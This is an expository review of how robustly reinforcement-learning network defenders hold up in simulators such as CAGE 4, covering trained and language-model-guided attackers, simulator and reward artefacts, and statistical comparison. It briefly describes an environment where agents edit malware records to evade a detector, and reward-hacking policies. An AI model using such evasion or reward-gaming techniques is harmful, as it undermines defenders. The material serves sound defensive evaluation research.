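Optimised attacks on learned security systems go back at least to 2018. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a system that the US Army Research Laboratory had helped to develop for a security operations centre, where analysts inspect alerts. The system decided each hour whether to call in extra analysts to keep the queue of alerts from growing too long, but it did not respond to intrusions itself.

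In the simulation, about 1,919 ordinary alerts arrived per hour and the regular analysts could inspect 1,920, which left almost no spare capacity. The defender could use up to 28,800 extra inspections over two weeks. An average wait above four hours was unacceptable. The defender had learned its policy against an attacker that added alerts at random.

Shah and colleagues froze this policy and trained an attacker to decide how many extra alerts to send each hour. The attacker could see the length of the queue and the defender's remaining budget, which is far more than a real intruder would know. They ran each test 500 times:

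| Attacker | Result |
|---|---|
| Same budget as the defender, with a daily limit | Average wait never above two hours |
| Same budget, no daily limit | Below two hours for 97% of the time, never above three |
| 10% larger budget, with a daily limit | Above four hours for 22% of the time |

The defender withstood an attacker trained to beat it, as long as the attacker had no more resources than the defender. This result is more convincing because, in the third test, the same training method produced a successful attack with just 10 per cent more alerts. The method's earlier failures were therefore probably not caused by an inability to learn. The PPO attacker in CAGE 4 failed a similar check when it did worse than the script.

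Shah and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a much simpler policy, in which the defender calls in enough analysts to inspect the excess whenever the queue passes a fixed length. They scored each run by its worst hour, from 0 for a wait of an hour or less to −1 for four hours or more. If the regular analysts work at a constant speed and the attacker's budget is no larger than the defender's, this policy has an expected score of at least about −0.3 against any attacker in their model. A failed attack can't establish such a limit. The learned policy did better than the simple one in tests but had no such guarantee.

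Both the tests and the proof assumed that the attacker sends extra alerts in multiples of 60, although nothing would force a real attacker to do so. The defender could add inspections only in multiples of 60, because it had to call in each extra analyst for at least 15 minutes, enough to inspect 60 alerts. Once Shah and colleagues allowed the attacker to send batches of 30, the newly trained attacker provoked the defender into using up its extra inspections on relatively few alerts. The average wait then exceeded four hours 12 per cent of the time, even with the daily limit.

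The attacker succeeded by using batch sizes that the original threat model had ruled out, even though they were easy to use and required no extra resources or access. The guarantee came from a model with the same restriction, so it did not cover this attack.

Shah and colleagues then retrained the defender on episodes that included the new attack, an approach taken from double oracle methods in game theory. The retrained policy let the queue grow longer before calling for help and kept the average wait below two hours 95 per cent of the time. The researchers trained further attackers with batches as small as a single alert and found no successful attack. This is encouraging because the same method had already found one serious weakness. However, the test covered only attackers limited to sending extra alerts, and an attacker might do something else, such as disabling a sensor.

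### Other attackers built on language models

Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, a preprint from May, use the language model differently. It suggests a target and a tactic every few steps, while a separate controller, the only part that learns, is trained with PPO to choose each action. The framework is meant for commercial systems that automate security responses, but the test uses H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 as the defender, so the results are evidence about that defender and not about any commercial product.

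Shaikh and colleagues report that their combined attacker was effective. Language models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters could not sustain a multi-stage attack when working alone, and models specialised in security achieved only limited compromise. These results seem to conflict with those of *Trident*, in which an untrained planner made the same defender lose 465 points. The division of work probably explains much of the difference, because that planner only had to adjust a working attack script, whereas a language model acting alone has to keep track of its progress over hundreds of steps. If a defender withstands an unaided language model, the reason may therefore be that the attacker was weak.

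The controller's reward has four parts. It gains whatever the defenders lose, plus points for progress, such as 5 for gaining user access to a host and 8 for its first compromise in a defended subnet. It loses a little for attempting steps in the wrong order. It also gains 1 point for following the language model's suggestion and loses 0.3 for departing from it. Following the suggestion at every step of a 500-step episode would earn 500 points, several times what H-MARL Expert normally loses against the standard attacker. Such rewards can make training easier, but they also mean that the attacker with the highest reward may not do the most harm. To use this attacker for a worst-case estimate, a tester should score it by the defender's loss and check whether it would do more harm if it were trained without the bonus.

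A sequel from September, *No One Architecture Fits All* by Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, compares six configurations of such attackers against an H-MARL defender over 200 episodes each. According to Rice and colleagues, it measures how often the attacker compromised hosts or disrupted operations, without using the reward. These rates are easier to interpret than a percentage change in a negative return, and with 200 episodes the standard error of each is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

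Rice and colleagues raise a doubt about the attackers. The CAGE 4 simulator silently ignores any command sent to an agent that is still busy with an earlier action. The standard scripted attacker waits for its action to finish, but the attackers in the September evaluation choose an action at every step, and the paper does not explain whether they wait. If they do not, the simulator would have ignored some of their commands, and the defender could look more robust because parts of the attack never ran.

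## How much of a score comes from the simulator and its reward?

A score also depends on design choices that have little to do with the skill of the attacker or defender, such as who moves first within a step or what the reward penalises. A benchmark artefact is the part of a score that comes from these choices. An artefact can hide a weakness, for example if the simulator ignores part of an attack. It can also make a robust defender look brittle if a test of a new attacker also changes the simulator's rules.

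### Who moves first

Each step of CAGE 2 contains one action by the defender and one by the attacker, and the simulator has to carry them out in some order. McFadden and colleagues trained three defenders in MiniCAGE, each with a different order, and tested each of them in all three conditions. The mean returns were:

| Order in training | Tested with defender first | Tested with attacker first | Tested with random order |
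|---|---|---|---|
| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 | −45.5 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 | −18.3 |
| Random | −19.9 | −28.4 | −24.6 |

The defender trained to move first lost more than four times as many points when the attacker moved first, a fall of 55.5 points. The attacker-first order is no harder in itself, since the defender trained in it lost only 15.8 points, so the whole fall comes from not having trained for that order. The defender trained on Meander lost slightly more, 60 points, by being unprepared for B-line.

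A likely cause is that the defender chooses its action from what it saw at the end of the previous step. That information is still accurate if the defender moves first, but may be out of date if the attacker does. Suppose the defender chooses Remove because it saw that the attacker has ordinary user access to a server. If the attacker moves first, it can gain root before the Remove takes effect, making the Remove fail. A defender trained with the attacker moving first has probably learned to allow for a move it can't yet see, which lowers its score little when that move has not happened. This may be why its worse result, −21.0, beats the −28.4 of the defender trained on random orders.

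Real attackers do not take turns, so a policy that depends on the turn order has a real weakness, which testing only in the training order will not reveal. A tester might also write a new attacker and run it in code that happens to reverse the turns. Much of the resulting drop in score could come from the reversal, but the tester would probably blame the new tactics. This mistake is easy to make because papers describe different orders as the default. McFadden and colleagues give defender-first as the original order in MiniCAGE, whereas Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), who all also worked on the McFadden paper, describe attacker-first as standard in CAGE 2 in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*.

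### Compromises that the reward misses

The order of moves also affects which compromises count. Simulators usually calculate the reward at the end of a step, so if the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. Bates and colleagues therefore proposed a ground-truth score, which for each step is

ground-truth score = maximum of (hosts compromised during the step, hosts compromised at its end)

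A lower score is better. In the paper's example, three machines are compromised during the step and two at the end, so the score is 3. The calculation needs the simulator's true state, so it can be used for evaluation but not by a deployed defender.

The experiments used the Yawning Titan simulator, with networks of 2 to 50 nodes joined in a line. The attacker always entered at the same node, attacked on 90 per cent of steps and never failed. One group of defenders earned 1 point for each step that ended with no compromised node. When the attacker moved first, these defenders earned the maximum of 100 points in 100 steps, but their ground-truth score was 0.90. The attacker had taken a node on about nine steps in ten, and the defender had restored it each time before the simulator calculated the reward.

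No defender could have done better with the attacker moving first, because the attack always succeeded before the defender could respond. The perfect return does not reflect any of these short compromises, but on a real network an intruder might steal a password before the machine was restored.

Bates and colleagues also trained and tested defenders in a setting that alternated who moved first at each step, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. With a reward that penalised compromised nodes and costly actions, the average ground-truth score (higher is worse) was 13.24, compared with 5.65 when the attacker always moved first and 3.99 when the defender did. The defenders had trained in the same order they were tested in, so the difference reflects a harder task. A fixed order therefore makes network defence look easier than it would be against an attacker with unpredictable timing.

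### Orders that the CAGE 4 simulator discards

In CAGE 4, actions take more than one step. Analysing a host or placing a decoy takes two, Remove takes three and Restore takes five. The documentation tells agents to wait for one action to finish before choosing the next. Rice and colleagues examined what happens when an agent does not wait. At every step, the simulator does the following:

1. It takes an order for each agent, either from the agent's policy or from another program that is running the test.
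2. It checks that the order is valid.
3. If the agent is idle, it starts the action. If the agent is busy, it discards the order, without an error message and without keeping it for later.
4. It calculates the ordinary penalties and then subtracts one point for every Restore ordered in that step, including any it has discarded.

If a defender orders a Restore at step 1 and repeats the order at steps 2 to 5, the simulator carries out one Restore, but the team loses five points. Rice and colleagues confirmed that four such repeated orders each lost the team one point and changed nothing on the network.

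The problem is hard to notice. The simulator's raw output includes a busy flag showing that an earlier action is still running, but the documented observation leaves it out. An agent built on that observation has to track how long its own actions take. The log records a discarded order as Sleep, as if the agent had chosen to do nothing. It also omits the reward for each step, so a researcher reading it would not see the extra penalties.

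The maintainers of CAGE 4 say that discarding these orders is intended. In 2024, a user also reported that the simulator counted rewards inconsistently for agents that it controlled itself. The maintainers replied that they would update the documentation but probably leave the code alone, because changing it would make it impossible to compare agents after the challenge. Their concern is reasonable, and the instruction to wait is clear. However, the README's reward tables omit the penalty for a Restore, and nothing warns an agent when it fails to wait.

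KEEP and H-MARL Expert already handle the discards. Both read the busy flag, and KEEP sends no new order while an agent is busy, while H-MARL Expert allows only Sleep. To measure what these checks were worth, Rice and colleagues switched them off and ran both defenders against the standard attacker:

| Defender | Return with check | Return without check | Points lost | Extra Restores ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
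| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

H-MARL Expert carried out the same actions with and without the check in all 100 episodes, so all 145.98 points it lost without the check were the penalty for discarded Restores. The penalty also accounts for KEEP's whole loss, within the uncertainty. The published scores of these two defenders do not include such losses, but an agent without a check could lose a similar amount and look much worse than it is. The two defenders are 50.89 points apart with their checks on and 4.49 points apart without them.

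Another of their tests shows even more clearly that the score can change when the defence does not. They removed the minimum gap between orders from KEEP's supervisor, which knows which hosts are compromised, and compared two versions. One gave orders even when the agents were busy. It issued about 402 orders per episode, of which the agents carried out about 74, and scored −520.29. The other waited until an agent was idle and scored about −193. The agents carried out identical actions in all 100 episodes, so the 327-point difference came entirely from penalties for orders that did nothing.

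The discards also led Rice and colleagues to conclude wrongly that H-MARL Expert's design was harder to supervise than KEEP's. Most of the difference they measured arose because H-MARL Expert's agents were busy more often, so more of the supervisor's orders were discarded. In this first test, the supervisor kept its usual 32-step gap but didn't check whether agents were busy. Against the impact-focused attacker, it recovered only 14.0 per cent of the extra loss for H-MARL Expert, compared with 48.7 per cent for KEEP. Only 35.8 per cent of its orders were carried out for H-MARL Expert, compared with 60.5 per cent for KEEP. When the supervisor waited for idle agents, it recovered 58.7 per cent for H-MARL Expert and 67.3 per cent for KEEP.

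The way a defender treats busy steps also affects what it learns. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without its check, using four training seeds. After 100 rounds of training, the version trained without the check scored higher for every seed. From 200 rounds onwards, it scored between 63 and 460 points lower for every seed, even when they switched the check on for the test. The check changes both which steps the learning algorithm uses and how it assigns rewards to actions, and the experiment does not show which change matters more.

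### What a Restore costs

A penalty for restoring a host is sensible, because the machine is unavailable while the defender reinstalls it. CAGE 2 openly includes such a penalty. In CAGE 4, the penalty makes up a large part of a good defender's score. KEEP orders 77.46 Restores per episode against the standard attacker, and the penalties for them make up 41.4 per cent of its total loss. H-MARL Expert orders 37.20, and the penalties make up 27.3 per cent of its loss.

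The difference in these penalties accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders. H-MARL Expert therefore scores better mostly because it orders fewer Restores, and much less because it limits harm to users. Its lead would not necessarily shrink to about ten points without the Restore penalty, because both policies learned with the penalty in place and might have behaved differently without it. Still, a security team that cared more about disruption than about reinstalling machines should not treat the whole lead as evidence of a better defence.

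### Was the Restore needed?

Recovery precision, the share of a defender's Restores that were justified, is one way to judge the defender without relying on the reward. Rice and colleagues calculated it for KEEP under two definitions. Under the ground-truth definition, a Restore is correct if the attacker was on the host just before the Restore finished, and 45.6 per cent of KEEP's Restores were correct. Under the evidence definition, a Restore is correct if an alert had named the host since the defender last cleaned it, and 71.6 per cent were.

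The figures differ because a host can have an alert without being compromised. CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so a defender has to keep a list of hosts with alerts to remember them. A host stays on the list until the defender cleans it, even if the alert was false. KEEP carries out about 77 Restores per episode, and about 35 of them are correct under the ground-truth definition, compared with about 55 under the evidence definition.

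Both definitions are useful if researchers say which one they use. The evidence definition measures whether the defender had a reason to act, and the ground-truth definition measures whether it acted on the right machine. The evidence definition can be misleading about robustness. An attacker that deliberately triggered alerts on clean machines could waste the defender's time, and every needless Restore that followed would count as correct. A slow defender can also score well, because the longer it leaves alerts unanswered, the more hosts count as correct targets.

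The timing of a measurement also affects the result. Rice and colleagues initially checked for the attacker after each Restore had finished. A successful Restore removes the attacker, so they counted almost all Restores as mistakes, and KEEP's measured precision was below 1 per cent.

Precision, even when measured correctly, doesn't account for compromised hosts that the defender never tried to restore, or for the penalties its orders incur. With the busier version of the supervisor, 65.2 per cent of Restores were correct by the ground-truth definition, a far higher share than with KEEP alone. That version still scored 333 points lower than KEEP because of the penalties for discarded orders.

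### What the reward encourages

CAGE 2 does not discard orders in this way, because all its actions finish within one step. *CybORG++*, by Emerson and colleagues, documented other faults in the original simulator, which Rice and colleagues summarise as invalid actions, an inconsistent reward and observations that showed too little. An inconsistent reward can train a policy to behave wrongly, and missing observations could make a defender look poor at detecting attacks it had no evidence of. Scores from before and after these faults were corrected are therefore not strictly comparable.

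A reward can also work as written and still encourage poor defence. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a policy that earns a high return by locking every account on the network. They found clear errors in how 17 of the 66 papers they reviewed turned a security problem into a learning problem, and minor errors in another six. The errors included rewards that did not match the security task.

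Bates and colleagues identify several questionable values in the CAGE 2 reward. The defender loses 0.1 points for each step that the attacker has root access to an ordinary operational host, the same as for a user machine, although the operational host is much closer to the critical server. An attacker moving through these hosts would therefore lower the score very little until it had almost reached the server. The large penalty for a Restore also encourages the defender to neglect user machines, even though every attack begins on one.

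They tested whether simpler rewards would produce better defenders. Instead of adding up many penalties, a *sparse* reward gives points only in a few situations. In MiniCAGE, one such reward gave 1 point for each step on which the defender kept the attacker contained in the user subnet. Another subtracted 1 point when the attacker disrupted the operational server, and a third combined the two. For each reward, they trained 25 defenders with PPO and tested them against B-line for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps:

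| Training reward | Ground-truth score | Ground-truth score in the worst 5% of results | Mean CAGE 2 reward per step | Disruptions of the operational server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE 2 reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | −0.99 | 0.03 |
| Points for containment | 1.29 | 3.11 | −1.37 | 0.28 |
| Penalty for disruption | 2.77 | 3.64 | −2.25 | 4.93 |
| Both | 1.35 | 2.93 | −1.01 | 2.56 |

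The ranking of defenders depends on the measure. Defenders trained with points for containment had the fewest compromised hosts on average, although their confidence interval slightly overlapped that of defenders trained with the standard reward. They also confined more than 90 per cent of the attacker's root access to user machines. But they let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often, and their worst 5 per cent of results were much worse.

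Even when agents are scored with the same reward, their ranking can depend on whether the scores are compared by mean or median. Defenders trained with the standard reward had the best mean CAGE 2 reward per step of the four groups, but their median was −1.09, behind the two groups that earned points for containment (−0.97 and −0.96).

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default if they match the defender's goal and the agent receives them often enough to learn. However, the ground-truth score counts a user machine and the operational server equally, so it favours defenders that keep the number of compromised hosts low. A factory that mainly wants to avoid stoppages might reasonably prefer the standard reward. Penalising only disruption worked badly, probably because a defender receives the penalty less often as it improves and so has less to learn from.

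These MiniCAGE defenders were also weak. A mean of −0.99 per step is about −99 over an episode, whereas the strong CAGE 2 entries that Kiely and colleagues tested lost only 11 to 14 points against B-line over the same number of steps. Bates and colleagues used standard training settings without tuning them, so their results may be better evidence of which reward is easier to learn from under those settings than of which would produce the best defender after thorough training.

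The evidence for sparse rewards is stronger in Yawning Titan. In the 50-node network with the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained with points for a clean network found the best possible policy, as did all 25 trained with both points and a penalty. None trained with either of the denser rewards did. The task was very simple, though, since the defender only had to restore the entry node at every step. The sparse reward was also easy to earn because the network started clean.

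### Could a random policy do as well?

A fixed rule that always restored the entry node would match the best learned defenders in that version of Yawning Titan. A high score in such an environment shows that the learning algorithm found the answer, but not that the problem needed learning. As a simple check, McFadden and colleagues recommend running a policy that picks actions at random. Anything it achieves comes from the environment and the choice of available actions, not from learning.

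McFadden and colleagues demonstrated the check on AutoRobust, an environment for disguising malware. The agent receives a record of what a malicious program did, such as the files it opened, and edits the record until a detector classifies the program as harmless. They trained some policies with access to the detector's internal state and others without it, and compared both with random edits over 20 runs. Random edits already performed well, so the available edits accounted for much of the trained policies' success. Access to the detector's internal state did not reliably help.

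This result concerns attacks on a malware detector and does not show that random network defenders do well. But it exposes a common omission. Of the 66 papers McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not clearly show that their agent did better than was possible without learning in the same environment, and another 18 showed this only partly.

In CAGE 4, KEEP and H-MARL Expert do far better than no defence, but that is an easy baseline. A short rule using the same observations and actions as the learned defender, such as restoring any host after its second alert, would be a harder and more useful one. If the rule's score drops far less than the learned policy's when the attacker changes, the policy is probably brittle.

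The same check is useful for evaluating attackers. If random actions do almost as much damage as an attacker trained against the defender, training has added little to the attack. The defender might be robust, or the simulator might make any attack succeed.

### Do artefacts explain the failures against new attackers?

Turn order cannot explain why the MiniCAGE defenders did badly when McFadden and colleagues swapped B-line and Meander, because the defender always moved first in that experiment. In CAGE 4, the Restore charge could in principle have contributed to the large falls against the impact-focused attacker. Separating it from the other losses, in points per episode, shows that it did not:

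| Defender | Attacker | Total loss | Restore charge | All other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | Standard | 187 | 77 | 110 |
| KEEP | Impact-focused | 1,116 | 74 | 1,042 |
| H-MARL Expert | Standard | 136 | 37 | 99 |
| H-MARL Expert | Impact-focused | 843 | 41 | 802 |

Both defenders used Restore about as often against the more damaging attacker as against the standard one, so the penalty for Restores hardly changed. Without that penalty, KEEP's losses rose more than ninefold and H-MARL Expert's about eightfold, compared with about sixfold when it is included. This nearly constant penalty therefore made both defenders look less brittle than they were.

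Discarded orders are also unlikely to explain this failure, because both defenders had their checks on and the impact-focused attacker, like the standard one, waits for its actions to finish.

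## Can published robustness results be compared?

Two defenders' scores can differ by chance even when the attacker, the simulator and the reward are the same. The simulator draws a new network and new user behaviour for each episode. Many learned policies also choose each action at random, for example Restore with 70 per cent probability and Analyse with 30 per cent. Training is also random, so training the same design twice produces two different defenders. A published score often reflects only some of this variation, and readers can rarely tell how much.

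### Where the variation comes from

Researchers control randomness with a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws a program makes. The CAGE 4 evaluation script seeds the environment but not the policy, so the same defender can get different scores on the same networks. When Rice and colleagues ran one two-episode test of KEEP twice with the same seed, the scores were −196.5 and −181.

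To separate the two kinds of chance, they ran KEEP on the same 100 environment seeds with four different policy seeds. The standard deviation between environment seeds was 21.03 points, and the standard deviation within an environment seed, where only the policy's draws changed, was 59.39. Variances add, so the variance of a single episode's return is

21.03² + 59.39² = 442 + 3,527 = 3,969

The policy's sampling accounts for 3,527 of the variance of 3,969, or 88.9 per cent (95 per cent interval 71.6 to 99.8). One episode has a standard deviation of √3,969 = 63 points, so the mean of 100 episodes has a standard error of 63 / √100 = 6.3 points.

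One different action early in an episode can send the attacker down another route, and the 88.9 per cent includes everything that follows, so it does not mean that KEEP acts almost at random. A few extreme episodes also raise the share, which falls to 72.0 per cent without the five most variable ones. H-MARL Expert had a similar share, 83.1 per cent over six policy seeds.

A tester can remove the randomness from the policy's choices by making it always take its most probable action. KEEP scored −552.22 in this mode, compared with −187.32 when it sampled its actions. Rice and colleagues found that researchers publish scores without saying which mode they used.

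### How many episodes does a comparison need?

The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. Suppose that each has a standard deviation of 60 points per episode, a figure borrowed from KEEP because the leaderboard gives none. The number of episodes needed for each defender is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (gap)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where none exists to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent *power*, meaning that it would detect a real gap of this size 80 per cent of the time. The factor of 2 is there because both scores are uncertain. For the leaderboard,

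n = 2 × 7.84 × 3,600 / 21.6 ≈ 2,600

With only 100 episodes per defender, the test would detect a real gap of 4.65 points about 9 per cent of the time, so the leaderboard is very weak evidence about which of the two entries is better. The estimate of 2,600 episodes depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. KEEP's four runs had standard deviations between 49 and 83 points, and the number of episodes needed would range from about 1,800 to 5,000 across those values.

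Under the same assumption, a hundred episodes give 80 per cent power to detect a gap of about 24 points, so the 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is unlikely to be sampling noise. Earlier challenges tested agents more thoroughly. According to *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, the first CAGE challenge, like CAGE 2, ran 1,000 episodes for every combination of attacker and episode length. Rice and colleagues note that the CAGE 2 leaderboard also gave confidence intervals and the seed, which the CAGE 4 leaderboard omits.

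Robustness tests need more episodes than ordinary ones because a damaging attacker makes the results more variable. KEEP's standard deviation rose from 63 points against the standard attacker to about 324 against the impact-focused one. Detecting a 50-point difference between two defenders that both varied this much would take about 660 episodes each, compared with 25 against the standard attacker.

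Against the impact-focused attacker, KEEP's loss grew by 222 points more than H-MARL Expert's, a difference of nearly five standard errors, but by a slightly smaller factor, 6.0 compared with 6.2. Which agent looks less robust therefore depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio. Running more episodes would not settle which measure to use, and the same choice made *Trident*'s percentages hard to interpret.

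### What pairing can save

Testers can reduce the noise by running both defenders on the same seeds and comparing them episode by episode. For two defenders A and B,

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is large if seeds that are hard for A are also hard for B. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which analyses an economic simulation, finds that pairing works best when results under the same seed are strongly correlated.

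In CAGE 4, pairing on the environment seed helps only a little, because the seed accounts for about 11 per cent of KEEP's variance. If two defenders varied like KEEP and the same networks were equally hard for both, pairing would reduce the 2,600 episodes in the leaderboard example to about 2,300.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a small pilot of perhaps ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired differences. The sample size then follows from

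n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (gap)²

Ten seeds would probably be too few in CAGE 4. When Rice and colleagues compared runs of the same defender, KEEP, on the same 100 environment seeds, the standard deviation of the differences ranged from 62 to 101 points, depending on the pair of runs. With that much variation, detecting the 4.65-point gap between the top two leaderboard entries would require about 1,400 to 3,700 seeds. The mean scores of two of the KEEP runs differed by 14.9 points, more than three times that gap.

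Pairing works much better for testing a small change to one defender. Rice and colleagues tested H-MARL Expert without its check for busy agents. The defender's actions stayed the same, so most of the random variation cancelled out, and the loss of 146 points had an uncertainty of only about ±4 points. With independent runs, the uncertainty would have been about ±15 points.

### A different training run gives a different defender

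More test episodes give a better estimate for one set of trained weights, but they do not show whether the training method usually produces a defender that good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs on the simulated robot HalfCheetah that used the same algorithm and settings and differed only in their random seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so one such result does not show how often this would happen.

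Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three different seeds, after repairing two faults in the released training program. They scored each finished copy four times over 100 episodes:

| Version of KEEP | Mean return | 95% interval over the policy's sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Released weights | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| Retrained, first seed | −316.72 | −339.08 to −294.35 |
| Retrained, second seed | −218.71 | −234.04 to −203.38 |
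| Retrained, third seed | −189.97 | −192.39 to −187.56 |

The scores of the three retrained copies span 126.7 points, over five times the width of the interval for the released weights. A paper that trained KEEP once as a baseline could therefore have reported a score near −190 or one near −317. Some of this spread may come from differences in learning speed, because two of the three copies were still improving when training stopped. The repository for the released weights does not record how long they were trained or how the developers chose them, so they may be typical or the best of many attempts.

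McFadden and colleagues found similar variation in MiniCAGE, where they trained 20 defenders with each of four settings. After 500,000 steps, a lucky run with an altered learning rate would have made that setting look second best of the four, although its average was lower. Two of the settings were still improving when training ended at 2.5 million steps, so longer training might have changed their ranking.

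The power formula also gives a rough estimate of how many training runs are needed. The final scores of the three KEEP copies have a standard deviation of about 66 points. If two training methods both varied this much, detecting a 50-point difference between them would take about 28 runs of each. A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain, but one run per method is clearly not enough. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, set out this kind of calculation for reinforcement learning and warn that the error rates can be wrong if the data break the tests' assumptions. KEEP's occasional extreme episodes make this a concern.

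McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. With very few runs, a result can be inconclusive even if every run points the same way. For example, the version of KEEP trained with its check for busy agents was ahead for all four seeds after 200 rounds. If the check made no difference, there would still be a 12.5 per cent chance (2 × (1/2)⁴) that all four seeds favoured the same version. The chance of such agreement falls below 5 per cent only with six or more seeds.

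### Five published tables

Rice and colleagues then examined the CAGE 4 leaderboard and the tables in four 2026 papers that compare a new defender or attacker with KEEP or a version of H-MARL. They looked for four facts about each score: which weights and code produced it, how the researchers sampled episodes and how much the results varied, what the score measured and in which scenario, and which attacker the defender faced. Neither the leaderboard nor any of the papers gave all four.

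Two of the papers propose new defenders. ACDZero, by Li, Tang and colleagues, plans its actions with a tree search, and HC-MARL, by Qu, He and colleagues, arranges its agents in a hierarchy.

| Source of the scores | Weights and code | Sampling and spread | What was scored | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard (2024) | Unidentified | One mean per entry, no seeds | Reward as returned by each entry's own code | Standard, but not named on the page |
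| *Trident* | KEEP retrained, exact weights unidentified | Standard deviation of three runs | Stated | Several, stated |
| ACDZero | KEEP's score matches the leaderboard's | Mean and standard deviation over 100 episodes | Recovery precision without a definition | Standard, stated |
| HC-MARL | Code only on request | Mean and standard deviation of ten test runs | Seven defenders in a five-defender challenge | Standard, stated |
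| Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues | H-MARL weights unidentified | 200 episodes, no spread or seeds | Stated | Six configurations, stated |

Some of these omissions could change a paper's conclusions. HC-MARL's two versions scored −131.6 and −146.2, and the table compares them with the −181.62 scored by H-MARL Meta, a weaker version of H-MARL. H-MARL's developers report −129.53 for H-MARL Expert, which is better than both HC-MARL scores, although its lead over the better one is well within sampling noise. HC-MARL also uses seven defending agents instead of the standard challenge's five, so the scores come from different tasks.

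ACDZero scored −150.03, about 44 points better than KEEP's −193.68. The ACDZero paper gives KEEP a standard deviation of 21.07, about a third of what Rice and colleagues measured. The discrepancy may have a simple explanation, but Rice and colleagues had not asked ACDZero's developers about it. Even if both defenders varied as much as Rice and colleagues found for KEEP, the lead would be nearly five standard errors, so sampling noise probably does not explain it. However, the paper does not give the number of Restores, so readers cannot tell how much of the lead comes from lower Restore penalties.

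The "±" sign can also mean different things. H-MARL Expert's developers report −129.53 ± 44.60, while *Trident* reports −132.63 ± 0.87 for the same defender. The 44.60 is the standard deviation across single episodes, and the 0.87 is the standard deviation of three averages, each over 500 episodes. Averaging 500 episodes would reduce 44.60 to about 44.60 / √500 = 2.0, so the two results are broadly consistent. Treating both figures as the same kind of uncertainty would make *Trident*'s result seem about 50 times as precise as the developers'.

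The choice of defenders also limits what published results can show. Researchers use KEEP and H-MARL Expert because they can run both. KEEP finished fifth of 14 on the challenge leaderboard, and H-MARL Expert, which came out after the challenge, would have finished third. None of the four teams above KEEP released code or weights, so nobody outside those teams can check whether their defenders fail against the same attackers.

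The audit is part of a single preprint, and its results on variation cover only two defenders. The audit's criteria are strict, so a table can fail them and still contain a sound result. For instance, the September evaluation by Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues defines its success rates clearly and recalculates them from its own records, but does not state the seeds or the exact defender.

### How common are these problems?

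McFadden and colleagues looked more widely at research applying deep reinforcement learning to security. Their searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 papers. They kept the 363 that came from leading conferences or had more than ten citations a year, then removed any that were off-topic, too short or not in English. The remaining 66 were published between 2018 and 2025.

Two reviewers checked each paper for 11 faults and marked each fault as present, partly present or absent. "Absent" included cases where the issue did not apply. The reviewers initially agreed on 81.5 per cent of the judgements. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.712. They settled disagreements through discussion and chose the milder rating if the evidence remained unclear. The numbers of papers were:

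| Fault | Present | Partly present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition of the learning problem | 4 | 35 | 27 |
| Incorrect model of the security task | 17 | 6 | 43 |
| Partial observability ignored | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Training settings not reported | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Variation between training runs not analysed | 38 | 6 | 22 |
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| Use of reinforcement learning not justified | 8 | 21 | 37 |
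| Gains not traced to the learned policy | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 39 |
| Unrealistic assumptions about deployment | 10 | 9 | 47 |
| Changes in the task over time not handled | 23 | 13 | 30 |

Every paper had at least two of the faults. The average was 5.8 per paper counting partial faults the same as full ones, and 3.0 counting only full faults.

Analysis of variation between training runs was missing or inadequate in 44 of the 66 papers (66.7 per cent), one of the worst results in the review. After a workshop with 25 specialists, Hicks and colleagues also reported that such analysis is often missing and that valid statistics require several independent training runs. Four of them also co-wrote the review, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

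The last row of the table is the most relevant to robustness. In 36 papers, about 55 per cent, the researchers did not deal fully with changes in the task over time. The most common omission was change in the behaviour of other actors, for example when an attacker never changes its tactics.

Other results are more favourable. The reviewers judged the environment sufficiently realistic in 39 of the 66 papers (59.1 per cent) and found realistic assumptions about deployment in 47 (71.2 per cent). But these figures are weak evidence about network-defence simulators, because only seven of the papers concerned autonomous cyber defence. Many of the others dealt with tasks such as web-security testing, where researchers can often use real applications.

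The review also excluded multi-agent systems, so it does not measure how common these faults are in the literature on CAGE 4, which has a team of five defenders. It excluded research on attacks against reinforcement learning itself, so its percentages do not cover most of the work that tests robustness by attacking a trained agent.

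## Do simulator results carry over to real networks?

A defender that does well in a simulator may still fail on a real network. Hicks and colleagues describe two gaps between simulators and real networks. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between a real network, with its users and attackers, and the simulator's imitation of it. The *modelling gap* arises when designers turn continuous network activity into the separate steps, observations, actions and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. An exact copy of the network would close only the virtualisation gap. A defender could still do badly on the copy if, for example, its observations left out evidence it needed.

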